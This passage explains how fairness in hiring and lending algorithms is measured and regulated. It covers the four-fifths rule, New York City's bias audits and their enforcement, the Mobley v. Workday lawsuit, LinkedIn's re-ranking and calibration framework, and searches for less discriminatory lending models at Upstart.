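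The four-fifths threshold is also stricter at some stages of hiring than at others. If an early screen passes 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83, which meets the threshold even though the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. If a final round selects 5% and 3.5%, the ratio is 0.70, which falls below the threshold even though the rates differ by only 1.5 percentage points. Small gaps also accumulate across stages, so two successive screens with a ratio of 0.85 each produce a combined ratio of 0.72.

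The Guidelines may not remain in force much longer. The Justice Department declared them unconstitutional in a June 2026 opinion, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The opinion also treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders object to this. If courts accepted that presumption, a gap in selection rates alone would no longer require an employer to produce evidence for its test.

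The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules in July. NT Lakis expects the change to have limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC has also withdrawn from disparate-impact cases and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the Guidelines. Rescinding them would not repeal the three-step test that Congress wrote into employment law.

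### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates what the city calls automated employment decision tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out which software counts. A computer must at least partly determine the tool's inputs or their weights, and the tool must produce a simple output, such as a score, a tag, a recommendation or a ranking. The employer must also use that output in one of these ways:

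- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It lets the output overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment.

Whether the law covers a tool depends as much on how the employer uses it as on the software. It covers a résumé score if the employer gives the score more weight than anything else, but not if the score counts no more than an interview. The law applies to screening at any stage for jobs based at an office in the city. It does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, according to the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

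Before using a covered tool, an employer must have had it audited for bias within the past year by an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio, as under the federal Guidelines. In the rule's own example, a résumé screen selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The selection rates are 52% and 44%, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

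The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for intersectional groups, which combine the two. The rule's other worked example, about software that scores applicants for "culture fit", shows why the combinations matter. It uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of a selection rate. Some of the results follow.

| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
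|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino applicants | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian applicants | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

Men and women score above the median at rates similar enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but Asian women do so only a third as often as Hispanic or Latino men. The groups are small, so a few people can change the result considerably. If two more Asian women had scored above the median, their ratio would have been 0.56.

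For this reason, auditors may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the résumé example, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio.

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

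The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law does not require them to act on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and continue to use the tool. The law requires the Guidelines' first calculation every year, but it does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, which the Guidelines call for when the ratio is low.

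### How the median can hide a gap at the top

Many tools produce only a score and leave the cut-off to the employer, so they have no selection rate. For these, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This gives one figure for a tool whose customers use different cut-offs, but it can be badly wrong for an employer that selects far more or far fewer than half of its applicants.

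Imagine a tool that scores 100 men and 100 women.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 18 | 2 |
| 60 to 89 | 32 | 48 |
| Below 60 | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group is above the median, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. An employer that interviews the 20 highest scorers will interview 18 men and 2 women. The selection rates are then 18% and 2%, and the impact ratio is 0.11.

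Using the median can also overstate a disparity. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 0.67. But an employer that rejects only the lowest 20 scorers might reject 10 men and 10 women, selecting 90% of both groups. Ratios at several cut-offs would reveal both problems. Gerchick and colleagues found published results for multiple thresholds, but the city does not require them.

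### What employers published

In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits, as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

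These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such software, or might have concluded that its software does not outweigh other criteria. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the research team, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish contained few low ratios. Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, nine of them below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

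The two findings differ less than they seem to, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: 2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, as in the smaller collection, and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. The ratios are not independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows why a single low ratio, especially for a small group, is weak evidence against a tool.

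Published audits may also be unrepresentative. In a companion study, people in the audit industry told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low impact ratio, since rejected applicants could use it in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city penalty at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. Their evidence is consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits but does not prove that they do.

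Missing demographic data are a further difficulty. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The city does not let auditors infer these traits with software. To see how much the gaps could matter, the researchers calculated the widest possible range for each group's selection rate. If S of a group's A known applicants were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the true rate is between

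S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x).

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that they all belong to the group and that the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, the highest selection rate of any group is 50%, and the audit has 50 unknown applicants. The reported ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

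By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits contained little information about real applicants. Employers without enough data of their own may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give large groups ratios near 1, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

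Auditors may also pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same analyses. A job seeker who reads one of these audits cannot tell how the tool affected applicants to the employer that posted it.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

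The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits. The city had taken the 32 names from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the ACLU, of employers known to have published audits, so its check could not detect employers that should have published an audit but had not.

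The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but it received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, 75% never reached the responsible department. In one case, the city told the caller to complain to the employer. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how few of the test calls reached it.

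The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and check bias audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

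### Mobley v. Workday

Publishing ratios does not compensate anyone who lost a job opportunity. Derek Mobley sought a remedy in federal court in California by suing Workday, whose recruitment software more than 11,500 organisations use. He alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs (HR Dive, 2026). He also alleges that the tools disproportionately screen out Black applicants, people over 40 and people with disabilities, in violation of federal and California law (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026).

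Employment discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, and Mobley does not allege that Workday was or would have been his employer. But in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of its customers, on the theory that they had delegated to it the task of advancing or rejecting applicants. She dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency. The EEOC had supported Mobley at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate, but it gave applicants a way to sue vendors, which New York City's law does not make responsible for audits.

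In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, so people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 could join. The standard at this stage is low, and the court examines the evidence more strictly once the parties have exchanged it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In March 2026 Lin held that federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. In June she allowed claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California law to proceed (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

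On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a position, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built the features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective.

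The company has also said that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would help against a claim of disparate treatment, but the tools could still have a disparate impact. The plaintiffs allege, for example, that the tools use gaps in employment, which can reflect an illness.

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show that a particular feature caused a substantial gap in outcomes. Mobley's own rejections, however many, cannot establish that. The plaintiffs need records of whom each feature scored, what it recommended and which group each person belonged to. They also have to compare people who applied for similar jobs, because combining results from many employers can produce a gap that doesn't exist at any one of them.

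| | Applicants under 40 | Selected | Applicants aged 40 and over | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A, selects 50% of each group | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Job B, selects 10% of each group | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

In this hypothetical example, the impact ratio for older applicants is 0.43 overall but 1.00 in each job. The overall gap arises only because more older people applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling jobs can also hide a gap within individual jobs if older people tend to apply for the less selective ones.

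Comparing applicants within each job avoids this error. Statisticians can then combine the results into one estimate, but that estimate describes a common practice only if the software worked similarly across those jobs. Workday's argument that its customers configured the features differently is therefore relevant to interpreting the estimate as well as to whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group.

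New York's published audits would be little help with the age claim, since they cover only sex, race and ethnicity. The four-fifths rule does not formally apply to age either. If the plaintiffs prove a gap, Workday could defend itself by showing that a reasonable factor other than age caused it. A race claim would be harder to defend against, because Workday would have to meet the business-necessity test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) treats whether a screening tool measures what the job requires as the central question of the Civil Rights Act. The best evidence would be records of how well people with different scores performed in the job, but Workday's customers could have these only for the people they hired.

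## The measures LinkedIn and other platforms chose for themselves

Employers cannot know how the people they reject would have done the job. But a platform such as LinkedIn records what follows each recommendation, including whether a recruiter sends a message or a member accepts a connection request, so it can test calibration as well as selection rates. LinkedIn has used both measures. In 2018 it began re-ranking recruiters' search results so that the top of each list matched the gender mix of everyone who met the search criteria. In 2023 it set out a framework that requires its AI models to be calibrated and leaves unequal results to be addressed through product design.

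### Search results that match the qualified pool

Recruiters use LinkedIn Recruiter to search for members by skills, job title or location. The software finds the members who match, and a model scores each one by the likelihood of a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the step that LinkedIn added after scoring. If p is a gender's share of the matching members, the first k places on the list should contain at least pk members of that gender, rounded down, and at most pk, rounded up. An algorithm called DetGreedy fills the places one at a time:

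1. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to the highest-scoring remaining member of that gender.
2. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining member of any gender that is still below its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the matching members are women. The top four men score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the top two women score 0.75 and 0.50.

| Place | By score alone | DetGreedy | Reason for DetGreedy's choice |
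|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.90 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 0.80 | Man, 0.80 | Highest score |
| 3 | Woman, 0.75 | Woman, 0.75 | Three places need at least one woman |
| 4 | Man, 0.70 | Man, 0.70 | Highest score |
| 5 | Man, 0.60 | Woman, 0.50 | Five places need at least two women |

In a three-week test in 2018 with several hundred thousand Recruiter users, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a random half. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the worse-represented gender typically received about 99% of its proportional share, up from about 77%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. An accepted message may not lead to a job, but recruiters did not seem to find the new lists less useful, and LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users.

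The measure amounts to equal selection rates among the people who match a search. LinkedIn could have aimed for the gender mix of all its members, but that target ignores qualifications. Geyik and colleagues say that customers wanted to find diverse candidates and that the rule was simple to explain. They add that it roughly satisfies equal opportunity, and even equal error rates. That is true only by definition, because they count everyone who matches the search as qualified, so the list cannot contain a false positive. If a recruiter asks for ten unbroken years of experience, women who took a career break are missing from the pool, and the re-ranking reproduces the resulting gender mix.

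### Calibration as the default for AI models

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment" and "product equity". In its example, a recruiter's search returns 80 men and 20 women, and women make up 20% of qualified candidates. Equal treatment requires the model to predict qualifications as accurately for women as for men. Equity might require showing more than 20 women, because of past barriers to qualifying. Under the framework, engineers are responsible for equal treatment, and product teams handle equity.

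LinkedIn requires a model to satisfy predictive parity when the product distributes something scarce, such as a place in search results. Its formal definition of predictive parity is that of calibration. When nothing is scarce, as when a member browses job recommendations, the model only has to serve every group to a minimum standard.

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that this rule may only maintain the status quo, and may even harm under-represented groups, but call it "a conscious choice". They argue that engineers don't know enough about a product's setting to trade equality against equity. Models also change over time, often without close monitoring, so a built-in preference for one group could have unintended effects. Calibration is meant to ensure that the algorithm adds no bias of its own while product teams work on bias from other sources.

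In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) argue for calibration in particular. They start from LinkedIn's stated mission of equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates. They reason that equally qualified people should do equally well, on average, once LinkedIn has recommended them. If women do better than men with the same score, the model has underrated the women.

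Yu and Saint-Jacques also wanted a measure that would not count a difference between groups' qualifications as bias. In their example, an employer hires everyone with at least a 60% chance of success. The four people hired from one group have an average chance of 75%, and the twelve hired from the other have an average of 78%. Comparing these averages would suggest bias, even though the employer applied the same standard to everyone. Comparing people with the same score avoids this problem.

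### When LinkedIn may use gender to correct a score

If a model fails the test, the 2023 framework prescribes these steps:

1. Find out why the gap exists.
2. Try to close it without demographic data, for example with better training data or additional relevant inputs.
3. If that fails, use demographic data in the least intrusive way, preferably by adjusting the scores after the model has produced them.
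4. Run a live experiment to look for side effects, and adopt the change only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.
5. Do not go beyond equal treatment to favour a group. Any such measure belongs to product design.

LinkedIn applied the steps to People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends other members' profiles to someone viewing a profile. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model underrated women. The engineers tried many remedies. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that the model scores a successful recommendation above an unsuccessful one.

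| Method | Uses gender | Gap in outcomes at equal scores | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Many more member features | No | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Best automated selection of features | No | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| More features and gender | Yes | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Gender as an input | Yes | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Separate score adjustment for each gender | Yes | 0% | 66.3% |

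The last method replaces each person's score with the success rate among people of the same gender who received that score. If women with a score of 0.20 form a connection 25% of the time, their score becomes 0.25. Unlike Oregon's separate cut-offs, this adjustment makes a given score correspond to the same success rate for women and men.

In a live test, the adjusted model increased clicks and other actions on recommended profiles by 2%. LinkedIn had worried that greater visibility would expose women to harassment, but women accepted 23.4% of connection requests, up from 20.3%, and reported 46 per million as unwanted, down from 47. The share of messages they replied to fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.6%. Here calibration gave women more visibility and made the product more useful, so LinkedIn did not have to choose between equality and equity.

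### Recruiters' bias in the predicted outcome

The same test gave the opposite result for InstaJob, a feature that notified members of new job postings. In the version Yu and Saint-Jacques examined, which LinkedIn has since withdrawn, men had better outcomes than women with the same score. Correcting the scores would have sent 17% more notifications to men and 22% fewer to women, while improving the outcome the model was built to predict by less than 1%. The correction would make the model fairer under LinkedIn's definition, but whether it would be fair in any wider sense depends on why the men did better.

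InstaJob's outcome counted as 1 if a notified member applied and a recruiter showed interest, as α if the member applied and no recruiter did, and as 0 if the member did not apply. LinkedIn keeps the value of α, which is between 0 and 1, secret. Imagine equally skilled women and men, 20% of whom apply when notified. Recruiters respond to half of the men's applications but, out of prejudice, to only 30% of the women's. A perfectly calibrated model would produce these average scores:

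| Value of α | Men's score | Women's score | Women's score as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.186 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.130 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 67% |

If α were 0.1 and LinkedIn notified everyone with a score above 0.1, men with the average score for men would hear about the job and women with the average score for women would not. This model would pass the test, but one that gave these women and men equal scores would fail it for bias against men. A calibrated model can therefore reproduce the recruiters' prejudice in full.

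Yu and Saint-Jacques accept that recruiters may be biased and that women may hold back from applying, but they class both as human bias, outside the algorithm's responsibility. They argue that changing who receives a notification will not make a recruiter less prejudiced, whereas drawing attention to applicants' experience instead of their names and photographs might. But they also describe a notification as an opportunity that LinkedIn fully controls. When the company withholds one because recruiters tend to ignore women, it adds a second disadvantage to the first, so the claim that a calibrated model does not compound existing bias fails in such a case.

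The example also shows that the framework relieves engineers of only some value choices. It settles which fairness measure they must use, which is a sensible thing for a company to decide centrally. But somebody still has to choose the outcome and set α, and in the table that choice moves women's relative score from 98% to 67%. Yu and Saint-Jacques left the fairness of a model's objective outside the scope of their paper, although in this example it matters more than any error in the predictions.

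LinkedIn's framework includes a partial remedy for inequality in its data. A group that rarely used the site will have few recorded successes, so a calibrated model may keep overlooking its qualified members. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest reserving perhaps 5% of sessions for showing candidates whose prospects are uncertain and learning from the results. This could find people LinkedIn knew too little about, but it would not help the women in the InstaJob example, because recruiters would ignore them in the reserved sessions too.

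### What product design was supposed to add

The framework relies on product teams to address what calibration does not correct. In August 2022 LinkedIn announced "diversity nudges", which, as HR Dive reported, recommend different search filters when a recruiter's pool is unbalanced. Recruiters can also hide candidates' names and photographs. The 2023 paper also classes the earlier re-ranking as a product measure. LinkedIn can therefore keep both calibration and re-ranking, but recruiters see only one list. In the DetGreedy example, a woman with a score of 0.50 takes fifth place ahead of a man with 0.60, so if the scores are calibrated, the list no longer ranks people by expected outcome.

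LinkedIn is right that a fair model does not guarantee a fair process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined seven stages of recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds candidates through a vendor's platform, TalentClue. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and the audit found marked inequalities by age and salary level. But the agency lacked key information about how TalentClue matched people to jobs. Such a customer cannot easily tell which inequalities come from the software and which from its own staff, so it can divide responsibility with the vendor only if the vendor shares that information.

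### Other companies' choices

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues compare LinkedIn's approach with those of Meta and Google. They say Meta's 2021 paper *Fairness on the Ground* also builds on predictive parity, but applies it to yes-or-no decisions and concentrates on people near the cut-off. Quiñonero-Candela co-wrote that paper too, which may help explain the resemblance. The narrower test makes sense for a single cut-off because the people who barely pass show what standard each group had to meet. In a ranked list every place matters, so LinkedIn checks the whole range of scores.

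Google's 2019 paper, *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, uses a measure called conditional equality, which LinkedIn's researchers describe as an attempt to equalize false positive rates. This measure is closer to ProPublica's test of COMPAS than LinkedIn's rule is, so the two companies' rules could require different changes to the same model. Google's rule suits flags that penalize people, such as by hiding their comments, because those who did nothing wrong have the most reason to complain. LinkedIn's rule suits scores used to distribute recommendations, where a company may care more that people with the same score have the same chance of the predicted outcome.

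Other platforms measure results more directly. Airbnb compares how often hosts accept bookings from guests of different races, which is a test of selection rates. Meta adjusts the delivery of housing advertisements by group, but it agreed to do so in a legal settlement.

The hiring vendor pymetrics designed its models to meet the four-fifths rule. Applicants played computer games, and a model compared their play with that of an employer's successful staff. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on earlier players whose sex and race it knew, and looked for a version whose impact ratios were at least 0.80. Wilson and colleagues audited this process in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Using the company's code and data, they confirmed that the software carried out the test as described. pymetrics paid for the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The audit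 did not establish that the games predict who will do a job well.

### An outside audit of LinkedIn's rankings

Anyone who can see a list of candidates and estimate their gender can check whether the list is representative. Behzad, Devic and colleagues did this without LinkedIn's knowledge in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025). They ran 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025 on Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product, and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and the name-based estimates matched their own manual labels in 95% of the cases they checked.

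In almost every search for which the auditors could collect most of the list, women were under-represented in the first 25 places compared with their share of the whole list. By about the 75th place the difference had nearly vanished. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the shortfall over the first 100 places was significantly larger than the average LinkedIn had published in 2019. The share of women who dropped out of the first 25 or 50 places from one day to a later one was also about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men. The auditors could not tell whether the people who dropped out had found jobs or the algorithm had moved them.

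Behzad and colleagues concluded that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by gender, because the imbalance fades further down the list. This inference is weak because the proportions in the first k places have to match those of the whole list by the time k reaches the end, and many of the lists were short. If 30 of 150 candidates are women, even a random order will usually put the share of women in the first 100 places within 5 points of 20%. DetGreedy would also put exactly five women in the first 25 places. The gaps near the top suggest that LinkedIn has changed the algorithm or that Recruiter Lite works differently. The auditors also never saw a diversity nudge.

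Outsiders could not test calibration, because only LinkedIn knows which candidates recruiters contacted and which of them replied. LinkedIn's move from representative lists to calibrated scores therefore made its fairness standard much harder for outsiders to check.

### LinkedIn's position in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 many women wrote on LinkedIn that their posts reached more people after they changed their profiles to appear male. The Independent reported that Cass Cooper, a Black writer, reached fewer people after she made the same change. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of gender from that of a post's subject or timing. Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, who co-wrote the 2023 framework, responded that its systems do not use age, race or gender to decide what appears in the feed. She also told the *Washington Post*, in a story that Business Report (2025) reprinted,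 that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how a member's content appears in search. LinkedIn said that it uses demographic data only to test the feed, according to TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* These statements concern posts and the feed, so they do not show whether LinkedIn still re-ranks candidates by gender in Recruiter or adjusts scores in People Also Viewed.

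The testing has continued and now covers race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity. For its tests, the company uses a member's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups, and counts them partly in each. Encryption prevents the team that holds these estimates from linking them to members' results, and LinkedIn deletes the individual data after each test.

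One test adapts calibration to ranked lists by comparing people from different groups who appear next to each other. It checks whether the higher-ranked person does at least as well, on average, as the one below. With this test, LinkedIn found no significant bias in the top six places of a system that ranks members when it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else. In a second test, on another system, it found no significant racial differences in the quality of the recommendations viewers received.

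Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. Errors in estimating race make real differences look smaller. If one group succeeds 50% of the time and an equally large group 40%, and LinkedIn assigns people to the right group only 70% of the time, the measured rates will be 47% and 43%. LinkedIn also treats a difference as significant only if the groups' margins of error do not overlap, but two figures can differ significantly even when their margins overlap. In the second test, every group's quality score was below 80% of the average for the system's full test data, which suggests that the people tested were not typical users.

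A third test, for models that flag people for further review, compares how often each group is mistakenly flagged. Osoba and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but their formula divides by everyone in the group, as Amsterdam's false positive share did. It can therefore show a gap between groups whose false positive rates, as usually defined, are equal. LinkedIn has added this error-based measure for cases where a flag is a burden, but still uses calibration for scarce opportunities.

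If these tests find a racial gap, LinkedIn will have fewer ways to close it than it had for gender. The adjustment that worked in People Also Viewed requires a member's group each time the model produces a score. But the race system never assigns anyone to a single group, and it keeps no estimates that a model could use.

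## Less discriminatory alternatives in consumer lending

A lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, whereas LinkedIn can observe the outcome of nearly all its recommendations. Partly for this reason, American lenders and their critics argue less about error rates than about the gap between groups' approval rates and how much accuracy a lender would lose by narrowing it. To weigh the two, they search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap. In the best-documented search, an independent monitor found a model that would have approved more Black applicants at Upstart, an online lender, but the monitor and the company could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should have to risk. In July 2026 a federal regulator removed the rule that had given such searches much of their legal force.

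### Why lenders compare approvals and accuracy

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through Regulation B. Until July 2026, the regulation included an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. Lenders also generally design their models to meet the regulation's definition of "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The first step of the effects test therefore called for comparing approval rates, and the second for showing that the score predicted repayment.

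*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains why Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored Upstart, followed the legal test instead of an academic fairness measure. The report, the first of four public reports under that title, cites Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that such measures conflict, and notes that many of them do not fit the legal test's three steps. It also rejects equal accuracy as a complete defence, because a model may predict default equally well for every group and still cause an approval gap that another model would reduce. On this view, the calibration that Flores and colleagues found in COMPAS would not have been a complete defence for a lender.

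Like employers, lenders lack the data to calculate error rates, because they never learn which of the people they refused would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses many Black applicants, its successor can repeat the mistake because its training data includes no repayments by those applicants. Relman Colfax warned in its third report (2022) that this problem would affect both Upstart's model and any alternative to it.

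Even the approval gap is an estimate. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but other lenders usually do not have it. A common substitute, which the CFPB has used itself, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups.

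Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. Relman Colfax then counted such a person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

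As in LinkedIn's tests by race, errors in these estimates can make a real gap look smaller. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were so unreliable that the monitor did not test for disparities affecting these groups.

### How a search works

An LDA search needs data on applicants' likely groups, but the model that comes out of it does not use them. The developers proceed roughly as follows:

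1. Build the most accurate model they can and measure its approval gap.
2. Train many variants, each of which leaves out different inputs or changes the settings that control training.
3. Measure each variant's accuracy on loans it was not trained on, and its impact ratio, which here is a group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group.
4. Discard any variant if another is more accurate and also has a smaller gap.
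5. Decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose, and take the variant with the smallest gap within that limit.

Imagine a lender that trains four alternatives to its current model.

| Model | Prediction error | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 500 | 0.82 |
| B | 502 | 0.85 |
| C | 505 | 0.84 |
| D | 508 | 0.88 |
| E | 520 | 0.93 |

Model B has a lower error and a better impact ratio than Model C, so the lender can rule out C. Among the other four models, the lender can improve the impact ratio only by accepting more error. A lender that accepts no extra error keeps A, one that accepts up to 10 points moves to D, and one that accepts 20 moves to E.

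A lender can narrow the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, because an input may add little once the model has the others, yet still lower one group's scores. The ACLU found such an input in Allegheny County's juvenile probation records. Upstart said its model had more than 1,500 variables, too many to try every combination, so the monitor used an optimisation program to look for promising ones. The resulting model applies one formula and one set of thresholds to everyone, whereas Oregon used separate cut-offs.

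The law did not specify how much predictive performance a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. Under Regulation B's official commentary, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while under the federal housing department's rule it only had to serve the same interest. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes lenders that reject any alternative that lowers the KS statistic by more than 5%. This statistic measures how well a score separates people who default from people who repay. If the current model's KS is 0.40, an alternative with 0.38 is acceptable. Some of these lenders already tolerate a 5% drop between a model's development and its later use before they rebuild it, so they would find it hard to justify rejecting the same drop when it reduces a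 disparity.

### What the bureau first asked of Upstart

Upstart opened its lending platform in 2014. The platform uses education and employment as well as credit records to predict how borrowers will repay and to set prices for banks and investors. In September 2017 the CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart. CFPB staff did not intend to recommend action against the company under the credit discrimination law, but the agency did not endorse the model's inputs.

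In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. It had to test its own model for calibration only if that model produced larger disparities than the traditional one. The calibration test checked whether people with similar predicted risk defaulted equally often in every group.

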